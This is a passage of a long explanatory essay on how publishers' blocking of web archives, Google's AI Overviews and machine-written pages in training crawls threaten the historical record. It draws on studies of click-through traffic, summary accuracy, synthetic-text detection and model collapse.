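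A promise by AI companies could eventually remove the reason for the blocks. On 30 October, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to honour a single standard instruction that lets sites opt out of AI training. AFP reported in The Straits Times' *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* that Microsoft and Google will not adopt it until 2027. It also covers only future training and does not stop crawling. Heer's objection will still apply unless the companies also follow the instruction for archived copies.

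### Other places to keep the news

Publishers keep their own archives, and a large paper's may be excellent but incomplete. Graham recalls that a senior researcher at the Times thanked him for material in the Wayback Machine that the paper could not find in its own files. A publisher also has motives that a library doesn't, such as keeping advertisers. In late October 2026, many old articles went offline at Jezebel, a feminist website that the media company Paste bought in 2023. Anna Merlan, a former Jezebel writer, reported in *The mysterious disappearance (and reappearance) of Jezebel's archives* (Mother Jones, 2026) that insiders blamed a list of 4,000 articles whose headlines might put off advertisers. Paste's publisher, William Sagan, disputed her account and told the Washington Post that the site had deleted nothing and sometimes moved old articles back to draft. Some of the articles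 returned within a day or so without their pictures, and Merlan's mostly lacked her name.

A volunteer is comparing Jezebel's site with copies in the Wayback Machine to find out which articles Paste removed, an effort Safeguarding Research/Culture (2026) has publicised. The comparison is possible only because an outsider had made dated copies before the removals, and Paste could have altered any copies of its own.

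The magazine Salon, a larger example, announced on 5 November 2026 that it was closing after 31 years. Nobody outside the company knows how long its site will stay up. The Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism* (2026) reports that readers can find more than 250,000 Salon articles in the Wayback Machine, because the archive had been copying them for nearly three decades. If Salon had blocked the crawler in 2025, the survival of its last year of articles would depend on whoever owns the address next.

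Commercial databases such as Factiva and LexisNexis sell the text of articles from thousands of newspapers, which suits researchers at rich universities. Most leave out the layout and many of the pictures, and they hold articles only under licence. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that publishers needed freelancers' permission to include their work in these databases, the New York Times removed tens of thousands of freelance pieces from them.

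Legal deposit, the old rule that publishers must give certain libraries a copy of each book, is more reliable because it does not depend on the publisher's goodwill. Since 2013, British law has let the British Library and five other libraries copy British websites without asking permission. Readers usually have to visit one of the libraries to see the copies, which would address most of the publishers' worries about scraping. The United States, where most of the blocking sites are, has no comparable scheme for the web as a whole.

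Publishers could agree to something similar. A reader commenting on Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* suggested that newspapers send the archive a private feed, which it would store now and open to researchers later. The volunteer's copy of Jezebel will probably stay closed in the same way for copyright reasons. Historians can wait for access, and publishers would give up very little, though they would have to trust the archive's security.

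Any of these would also reduce the dependence on the Internet Archive. Volunteers' programs have repaired more than 30 million dead links on Wikipedia and other wikis, largely with Wayback copies, so when the archive fails, much of Wikipedia's evidence becomes unavailable too. This happened for several days in October 2024, when attackers forced the archive offline. A single exclusion request can also hide all of a newspaper's archived pages from the public. Printed newspapers were harder to withdraw because dozens of libraries held the same back issues, and a publisher would have had to persuade each library separately.

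### What a model could give back

Suppose a developer trained a model on a local paper's report of a council meeting, and the page has since vanished without an archived copy. The capacity estimate for Llama 3.1 70B averages about one bit for every 60 tokens of training text. At that rate, a 600-word report, which has about 800 tokens, would get about 13 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store two letters. Famous texts take up far more than the average, which leaves even less for a report that no other site repeated. The model almost certainly could not recite the report, and probably could not say how the councillors voted.

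A language model is more likely to retain a New York Times investigation than a local paper's story, because other sites quote and copy the Times much more. In its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Times alleges that their products can reproduce substantial passages of its reporting. Local papers make up nine tenths of the blocking sites in Nieman Lab's count.

Even a model that had kept the facts of a story could not replace an archived copy. Newspapers revise stories after publication, sometimes without a note, and the Wayback Machine dates each copy it makes. A historian can compare Monday's version with Thursday's and see that a minister's quotation has gone. Training a model on both versions adjusts the same parameters twice and keeps neither date. If the minister later denies the remark, a chatbot's account of it proves nothing, whereas lawyers and courts already use copies from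 the Wayback Machine. Retrieval does not help if the page no longer exists anywhere.

A model might still help a researcher look for a lost series. If it can supply the reporter's name or the year, the researcher knows which microfilm or database to search. The developer may also have kept an exact copy in the training text, but that text is private and historians have no right to see it.

The Baltimore Banner admits the AI companies' crawlers but blocks the archive's. The only outside copy of a Banner story may therefore now be on an AI company's servers, where the public can get only what a chatbot generates. Ganguly says the Banner may lift its block later. If it does, the archive will be able to copy only the stories still online.

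## Google's AI Overviews and the pages they summarise

A page that stays online can still lose readers if a search engine summarises it for them. Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches, and since May 2024 it has answered many of them with a short machine-written summary called an AI Overview. Google says more than 2 billion people now see these summaries. They appear by default, so even people who have never chosen to use a chatbot read a language model's account of a subject before they reach any link to a page about it.

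### How Google makes an overview

When someone enters a search, Google's software first estimates whether a summary would add anything to the ordinary results and whether it can produce a good one. Google does not publish the criteria. If the search qualifies, the software retrieves web pages, and a version of Gemini, Google's language model, summarises them. The summary usually appears above the ordinary results and links to the pages it cites. A computer screen shows up to three of these links at first, while someone on a phone may have to tap "Show more" to see any.

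In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, most of them short phrases about sport or entertainment. Only 14 per cent of all the searches produced an overview, but 65 per cent of those phrased as questions did. Many questions about the past begin with "how" or "why", and the rates for questions beginning with these words were 84 and 73 per cent respectively. A typical overview cited eight pages. Nearly 30 per cent of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

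### How many people open the originals

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They paid American adults to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks early in the year. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95 per cent of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure if there had been one.

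Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and PPC Land, a news site for marketers, describes the new version. Overviews came up on about 41 per cent of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.62 times when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 times when it didn't. Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, puts the drop at 39.8 per cent, up from 38 per cent in the first version. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the overviews caused the difference. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, adds that the effect reversed when the researchers swapped the groups.

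The share of searches that ended without a click to any outside site rose from 54 per cent without an AI Overview to 73 per cent with one. More than half of these searches already ended that way, so AI Overviews have strengthened an existing habit.

People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with Google than those who did not, and found information no easier to get. However, the survey covered two weeks of searching as a whole, and most searches in both groups had no overview, which weakens this evidence. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, also point out that a search without a click can be a success, since the answer may be on the results page. Clicks measure how often people went on to a source, but not whether they learned what they wanted to know.

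Another 295 participants had all their searches redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for the group using ordinary Google. The comparison is only suggestive because so many of the AI Mode group dropped out or bypassed the redirection.

Few of the remaining clicks go to the pages that an overview cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), again for the Pew Research Center, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a cited source in about 1 per cent of their visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview. The study was not randomised, so some of that gap may come from the kinds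 of questions that trigger overviews, although it remained when the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the search. They also collected the results pages in April, so some of the overviews may not have appeared in the original March searches.

In their field experiment, Agarwal and Sen attribute about 8 per cent of clicks to citations, or three clicks for every hundred overviews, which is somewhat higher than Pew's figure. Pew counted only the first three cited sources and only each person's next action. By either measure, people seldom use the links that would let them check an overview.

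Chatbots may be no better at sending readers to original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4 per cent of people said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. But the 4 per cent is a share of all respondents, few of whom get news from chatbots.

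### What Wikipedia lost

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimated how many readers Wikipedia lost to AI Overviews. Wikipedia publishes monthly counts of search-engine visits to each article. Google turned overviews on for all American users in May 2024 but had not done so in Germany or France by the end of that year. Since about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic is American, the researchers compared 499,927 English articles with their German versions.

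The average English article in this sample got 4,222 visits a month from search engines before the change and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7 per cent. The German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8 per cent. If the English articles would otherwise have declined at the German rate, the rest is the effect of the overviews:

$$\frac{1 - 0.157}{1 - 0.108} = \frac{0.843}{0.892} \approx 0.945$$

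This is a loss of about 5.5 per cent. The same comparison with French articles gives 4.8 per cent. Together they imply about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia each month.

In February, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had put the loss at about 15 per cent, and Xu and colleagues still cite that figure. According to Search Engine Journal, the early versions used daily page views, which include people who did not come from a search engine. The August revision replaced them with search visits and added the German and French comparisons, and another revision followed in September. The estimate shrank by two-thirds when the method changed, so it deserves some caution. It also still depends on the choice of language, because a comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5 per cent. Another event in 2024 could also have reduced searches in English but not in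 German or French.

Wikipedia's 5 per cent loss is compatible with the 40 per cent loss in the field experiment because the two figures are averages over different things. The experiment's figure covers only searches on which an overview appeared. Across all searches, the loss was roughly one click in six. The Wikipedia figure covers every visit from a search engine, including visits by people in countries without overviews and by Americans whose searches did not trigger one. If the whole loss came from American readers, they made about 13 per cent fewer visits. If overviews also appeared on a third of the searches that would have taken them to Wikipedia, visits from those searches fell by nearly 40 per cent, as in the experiment. The actual share for 2024 is unknown, so this arithmetic shows only that both results can be true.

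### Google's objections

Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches skewed. It objected to the Wikipedia estimate because the visit counts combine all search engines and so cannot isolate visits from Google. Yoganarasimhan answered that the other engines send little traffic and that the analysis relies on the timing of the rollout. The reply is fair, given Google's large share of the search market.

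Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with the year before, but gave no numbers. The total could be stable even if every overview reduces clicks, provided people search more than they used to. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between their groups, but their two-week experiment was too short to detect a slow change in habits. Reid also argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In the experiment, however, people who clicked through from pages with overviews stayed on the websites no longer than people who clicked through from pages without them, and went back just as often.

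Overviews do link to a wider range of sites, as Google claims. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the ten most common sites received 30 per cent of the citations in overviews but 55 per cent of the links on the first page of results. Some sites may gain from overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found more comments and commenters on the discussion site Reddit after overviews arrived. Overviews cite Reddit often, and it had less to lose than Wikipedia because it doesn't usually rank near the top of the ordinary results.

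### How faithful the summaries are

Skipping the originals would matter less if the summaries were reliable. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and used another company's language model to compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The model found support for 89 per cent. No cited page mentioned another 7 per cent, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and for the remaining 1.4 per cent the cited pages conflicted with one another. One overview described Artemis II, NASA's crewed Moon mission, as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

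The figure of 11 per cent for unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers did not collect the text of cited videos and social-media posts, and the rate would be about 5 per cent if those pages supported every claim they might have. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the program saved the page. But the average overview makes 13 claims, so even a modest rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews, and only 42 per cent had support for every claim.

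Citing more credible websites would not make AI Overviews more faithful to their sources, because faithfulness had little to do with the sources' credibility. The cited sites are already fairly credible. They averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, on which Reuters scores 1 and Facebook 0.41, while the whole first page of results averaged 0.61. However, the top three results scored slightly higher than the cited sites, and they lost the most clicks in the field experiment. Overviews therefore tend to keep people away from pages that are about as credible as the ones they cite.

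The audit also cannot detect what a summary leaves out, because a claim passes if any cited page supports it. The one-line summary of the Saipan diary would pass, although it omits how the girl knew about the suicides.

Journalists who judged whole answers were harsher. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), 22 public broadcasters put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of 2,709 answers from May and June 2025, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31 per cent and accuracy in 20 per cent. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while each of the others had them in less than 25 per cent. The study tested chatbots, so its results do not apply directly to AI Overviews.

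Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The answer presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of them. It took another claim from a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. To find out who had first made the claim, a reader would have had to follow the reference on Wikipedia and get access to the article.

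The broadcasters' 45 per cent looks much worse than the audit's 11 per cent partly because the broadcasters counted answers and the audit counted claims. In the audit, 58 per cent of the overviews contained at least one claim their sources did not support, though a journalist would consider many of those faults too small to be significant.

Between the BBC's first test and this one, the share of chatbot answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent to 37 per cent on the BBC's own questions. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A Polish readership-research body has since repeated the exercise and got similar results, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza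 wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). The British fact-checkers Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right, but TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* mentions one from DeepSeek on 15 September that still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

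Only one of these newer tests compared chatbots with the summaries above search results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. In this small sample, chatbots with access to web search exposed people to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search links did, while AI summaries did so more often than the links.

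### From an unread page to a lost one

A page that nobody reads is still part of the record, and a historian may open it in fifty years if it survives. Pages disappear for many reasons unrelated to AI, but overviews could add to the losses by reducing visits. With fewer visitors, a site may bring in less money or attract fewer volunteers. Its owner may then stop maintaining it, and eventually there may be nobody paying for the server.

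The fall in visits is well established, but the resulting loss of income is less well measured. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cite, and those advertisements earn nothing from a person who never opens the page. Clicks on the sponsored links in Google's results did not fall in the field experiment. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a site funded by advertising would lose between 11 and 37 million dollars a year if it lost as many visits as Wikipedia, though the figure is only illustrative because Wikipedia carries no advertising. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 per cent of its advertising revenue, and The Planet D, a travel blog, shut down after its traffic fell by 90 per cent. Other causes, such as a change in Google's ranking, could have contributed in both cases.

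In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had dropped by about 8 per cent in a year. It blamed generative AI and social media, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer of the volunteer editors and donors Wikipedia depends on. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that AI Overviews have reduced the number of either, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not study editing or donations. They cite earlier research suggesting that editors contribute more when they have a larger audience, and studies that found people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared. The Wikipedia articles most similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers than others after ChatGPT launched, but the evidence that people also edited them less is weaker.

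Payments could make up for some of the lost income. Google and several other AI companies pay the Wikimedia Foundation for fast, large-scale access to its articles, a service that brought in 8.3 million dollars in 2024–25. Agarwal and Sen doubt that small publishers have the bargaining power to get such deals. Payments also do not replace the readers who would have become Wikipedia editors.

There seems to be no documented case of a page that disappeared because of AI Overviews. The Planet D comes closest, but a site can stay online for years after its owners stop adding to it, and the Wayback Machine may have copies unless the owners blocked it. It is also too early to expect much evidence, because losses in Pew's sample of web pages built up over a decade and AI Overviews are only two and a half years old.

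If the pages disappear, overviews will get worse too, because Gemini writes them from what Google can still retrieve. Xu and colleagues expect that a shortage of good sources would make overviews rely more on social-media posts. The overviews would probably read as smoothly as before, and hardly anyone would notice the change in sources because so few people follow the links.

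## Machine-written pages in the crawls that train later models

Language models wrote some of the pages that Google's software now finds and summarises. The same pages end up in crawls, the bulk collections of web pages that developers use for pretraining, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. Researchers have warned since 2023 that this could make each generation of models worse than the last, and that models would lose rare facts first. The risk depends on how much of the web is now machine-written and on whether older, human-written pages stay in the training data.

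### Counting synthetic pages

Three studies from 2026 measured the synthetic share of the web, and their headline figures run from 10 to 35 per cent.

The highest figure comes from Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they sampled pages that the Wayback Machine had first saved in that month. They took the longest paragraph of each English page and ran it through Pangram, a commercial program that sorts text into human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated. The combined share of the two AI categories rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT came out to about 35 per cent by the first half of 2025.

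In August 2026, Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reported a much lower figure. Pew ran an open version of Pangram on 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 per cent. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

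The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, appeared in October. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 of Common Crawl's crawls. They estimate that 24 per cent of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had written or edited.

Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates cover only new pages and others cover all pages in a crawl. Dolezal and colleagues looked at pages when they first appeared in the archive, but a crawl also includes pages that people wrote in 2012 and left online. The machine-written share of a crawl can keep rising after the share among new pages has levelled off, because new pages continue to add to and replace the old ones. According to Visokay and colleagues, the share in the crawl rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen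 by 8.1 points a year since.

The two figures of 35 per cent agree partly by luck, because they cover different sets of pages. One covers pages that the archive first saved in the spring of 2025, some of which may have been online for years, while the other covers pages from December 2022 to July 2026 whose owners dated them.

That leaves a gap between Pew's 10 per cent and Visokay and colleagues' 24 per cent, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. The gap is wider when the comparison is limited to English, the only language Pew covered. Synthetic text is more common in English, and Visokay and colleagues put its share of English pages at 33 per cent. A difference in how the two teams dealt with the detector's mistakes explains part of the gap.

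### Correcting a detector's count

A detector flags some human text by mistake and misses some machine text. Call the true share of synthetic pages *p*, the share of synthetic pages that the detector catches *s* (its sensitivity), and the share of human pages that it wrongly flags *e* (its false-positive rate). The share of all pages that it flags, *f*, is then

$$f = s\,p + e\,(1 - p)$$

and solving for the true share gives

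$$p = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

In tests on English pages, the open detector caught about 72 per cent of fully machine-written text and wrongly flagged about 4.5 per cent of human pages. Suppose it flags 250 pages out of 1,000. Correcting for both rates gives (0.25 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or about 0.304, so about 304 of the pages are synthetic. The detector would catch about 219 of those and wrongly flag about 31 of the other 696, which adds up to the 250 flagged.

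At these error rates, false positives and missed synthetic pages cancel out when about 14 per cent of pages are synthetic. A raw count is too high below that level and too low above it. In 2021 the same detector would have flagged 45 of every 1,000 pages as synthetic, when hardly any were.

Visokay and colleagues used a version of this equation that combines two detectors and allows the error rates to differ by language, length and type of site. To measure false positives, they ran the detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022 and treated nearly every flag as a mistake. The open detector did much worse on pages that mix English with another language, flagging 28.5 per cent of them. As a check, they ran a newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

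Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires texts that a model is known to have written. The open detector caught between 66 and 100 per cent of the English texts with some AI involvement, depending on the collection. In the example above, a sensitivity of 66 per cent would put the true share at 33 per cent, and a sensitivity of 100 per cent would put it at 21 per cent, so the published margin of error, 22.9 to 24.4 per cent, looks too narrow. Outside English the detector caught only 36 per cent, so the correction nearly triples the raw count, and the estimate of 17 per cent for non-English pages depends heavily on one test collection.

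Pew did not correct its count for detector errors. If its settings caught 72 per cent of synthetic pages and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, the correction would raise its figure only from 10 to about 13 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of pages and settings. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as menus and login screens, which removed about two-fifths of the pages in the crawls. Pew kept short pages. It also used a more cautious detector setting, which flagged only about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT but also misses more synthetic text. Nobody has yet run both methods on the same pages to measure the effect of each difference.

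All three studies count text that a model has edited as well as text that it has written. The 24 per cent may include a page by a local historian who spent a year in the archives and then asked ChatGPT to tidy the English, along with a site that publishes a thousand invented biographies. The counts cannot separate these cases, although they affect the quality of the record very differently.

Synthetic text is more common on obscure sites than on prominent ones. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. The share of pages containing synthetic text was 11.6 per cent in the top group, which includes Harvard and the European Union, and 27.5 per cent in the bottom group, which consists of small businesses, clubs and personal sites. It was 29.5 per cent on .com sites and about 6 per cent on American government and university sites. Visokay and colleagues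 also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues, who found AI use in roughly 9 per cent of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local papers. A fact that exists on only one web page is more likely to be on an obscure site than on a prominent one.

Training data may contain less synthetic text than the crawl it came from, because developers filter pages and weight some sources more heavily. They rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to work out how much synthetic text remains.

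### More alike, but not measurably less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues also tested how synthetic text affects the web's content. They compared the subject matter of pages using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Pages with synthetic text were 33 per cent more similar to one another than human-written pages were. The pages in a monthly sample also tended to be more alike when more of them were synthetic. Some of this may reflect who uses the tools, because firms that ask ChatGPT to describe their services will get similar pages.

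The share of false claims did not rise with the share of synthetic text, although most Americans in the study's survey expected accuracy to drop. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.19, and well within what chance would produce (p = 0.27). To measure accuracy, a model picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them.

This is more reassuring about ordinary facts than about history. The researchers counted a claim as false only if a checker found reliable evidence against it. Claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute went into a separate category, where an invented detail about an obscure person would usually end up. With only about 30 monthly samples, the test could also have missed a modest change.

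The test also did not measure omissions. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compares news articles with versions rewritten by models. The rewritten articles could look more varied than the originals by the same kind of measure that Dolezal and colleagues used, but they left out facts and added few new ones. Similarity scores are therefore a poor guide to how much information survives. Articles that a model combined from several sources omitted more than those based on one.

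### How a rare fact disappears

The fear is that omissions like these will build up when each model trains on the output of the one before, a process researchers call model collapse. Models first lose rare content, and later their output grows uniform and stops resembling the original data.

Suppose that one web page in every 10,000 mentions a certain ferry accident, and that a developer trains a model on 10,000 pages picked at random. Each pick has a 0.9999 chance of missing the accident. The chance that all 10,000 miss it is

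$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

or 37 per cent. A sample of a billion pages would be just as likely to miss a fact that appeared on one page in a billion, because in both cases the sample contains one copy on average.

Suppose the model is otherwise perfect and writes new pages about every subject in exactly the proportions of its training data. The next developer trains a second model on 10,000 of these pages and nothing else. If the first sample missed the accident, neither the second model nor any later one can learn about it, because none of their training pages mentions it. If the first sample included it once, the second sample again has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and every later sample could miss it too.

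The table gives the chance that a fact has disappeared after a given number of generations, depending on how many pages in 10,000 mentioned it at the start.

| Pages mentioning the fact | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |

A fact on 100 pages would almost certainly survive all ten generations. Geneticists call the same process drift when a rare gene variant dies out in a small population by chance alone.

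The ferry accident disappears within ten generations in 84 per cent of cases, but its average share across all cases does not change, because in the other 16 per cent it has spread to about six pages on average. A later reader would either find no trace of the accident or think it was better known than it was.

Real models are likely to lose rare facts faster than this perfect one. They are too small to store most of their training data, and the software that generates their text often favours the most likely words.

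### Training with and without the originals

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They further trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the set. They trained the next generation on those continuations and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real Wikipedia text less well than the first. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original articles in each round's training data, the decline was minor.

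The later models' output became more typical, with more and more passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have written, because each generation learned the previous one's mistakes as if they were facts. One test passage was about the builders of medieval English church towers. The first model trained on synthetic text continued it with a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and by the fifth generation the subject was something translated into more than 100 languages. The models were weak to begin with. Even the one trained only on real articles dated an "18th-century" church to the late nineteenth century.

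The most alarming results in the *Nature* paper that made model collapse famous depend on each generation's data replacing the data before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if the old data stays. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories, and after each round they either replaced the stories with new ones from the latest model or added the new ones to the existing set. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when the data was replaced, but stayed as good or improved slightly when it accumulated.

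The mathematics of a simple case shows why. Suppose that each generation fits a straight line to data points, and the next generation gets new points from that line with some random noise added. Let *E* be the expected squared error after the first fit. With replacement, each generation adds another error of the same size, so after *n* generations the total is *nE*, which grows without limit. With accumulation, the *i*-th batch is only one part in *i* of the data. Its noise can shift the line only about 1/*i* as far, which makes its squared error about 1/*i*² as large. The total then stays below

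$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E \approx 1.64\,E$$

however many generations follow. A larger pile of data is not enough by itself. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the data grow at the same rate but made all of it synthetic, the error still rose without limit, only more slowly.

Ott's master's thesis in mathematics, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthened such results for two simple kinds of model by proving that collapse is practically certain unless the data grows fast enough or the old data is kept. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the theory to networks of models that learn from one another. In that analysis, a model trained entirely on synthetic text can escape collapse if the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources.

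These results concern average error, and a rare fact contributes almost nothing to an average. If nine synthetic batches join the original one and none mentions the ferry accident, the page about it is still in the data, but it is now one page in 100,000. A model is unlikely to retain anything that appears so seldom. There is a hint of this in one of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, which trained image models on celebrity photographs. With accumulation, the later models still produced varied faces of men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories.

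Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, a review of 28 papers. They found eight different definitions of model collapse, so two teams could look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model had collapsed. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because developers do not replace their old data with the latest model's output, but they regard the disappearance of rare data as a real threat. Several of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their review is not an independent assessment of that work, but their distinction between average quality and rare content is sound.

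For now, most of the original human-written pages are still available for training. Common Crawl has published its crawls since 2008 and keeps the old ones, so a page that has vanished from the web can still be used to train a model. But Common Crawl has only ever saved a sample of the web, and it cannot save sites that block it. A developer who gathered only pages that are online today would get a collection in which machine-written pages have already begun to replace the originals. The web archives that historians need therefore also protect models from the worst kind of collapse.

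### Synthetic text made for training

Developers also produce synthetic text on purpose, to get more or cleaner training data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the largest public test of this practice, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text. For one kind, a model rewrote existing web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers. For the other, it wrote new textbook chapters from keywords or outlines taken from the web.

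Rewritten pages did no harm. When the amounts of data were large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary pages predicted text as accurately as models trained on ordinary pages alone, using only a fifth to a tenth of the data. The best share of rewritten text was about 30 per cent. Models trained only on the synthetic textbooks were notably worse at predicting many kinds of real text, a result Kang and colleagues compare to the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. Mixing a smaller share of textbooks with ordinary pages could still help when there was enough data.

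A plausible reason for the difference is that a rewritten page can draw names and events from the human-written original, whereas a textbook chapter written from keywords can contain only what the model had already learned. Even the good result is of little use to a historian concerned with facts, because the researchers measured how well their models predicted words on average and never checked whether details from the original pages survived the rewriting. They also studied only one generation, so their results do not show what happens when a model trained on rewritten pages rewrites the next set.

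Filtering is another defence, and developers rarely use synthetic text without checking it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, using a model that draws handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without a checker, but when an outside program rejected the bad ones in each round, they became nearly as sharp as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

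However, in the simple mathematical case that Yi and colleagues analysed, the model drifts over many rounds towards the checker's judgements, including its mistaken ones. A checker with no information about the ferry accident might well reject a correct sentence about it as an invention. Such filtering would keep a model's output plausible but would not protect facts found only on the original page.

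Having many different models may also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then pooled the models' output and trained all of them on the mixture, for ten rounds. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but four models did best over the full ten, because models in a group could partly correct errors that a single model would only repeat. The largest of these models had about 350 million parameters. Today's leading models also learn from much the same web, so they may differ less from one another than the models in the experiment did.

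### How many different claims models make

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that newer models gave more varied answers than older ones. If synthetic text were already narrowing what models know, newer models should give less varied answers. They sent 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, the same 200 kinds of request about each of 155 topics. The topics included democracy, K-pop, and 10 to 13 historical events and public figures from each of 12 countries. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped those with the same meaning.

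To measure variety, they borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of claims that belong to group *i*, the diversity is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

This gives the number of equally common claims that would produce the same variety. Four claims that each make up a quarter of the answers have a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 97 per cent and the other three 1 per cent each, the diversity is about 1.2.

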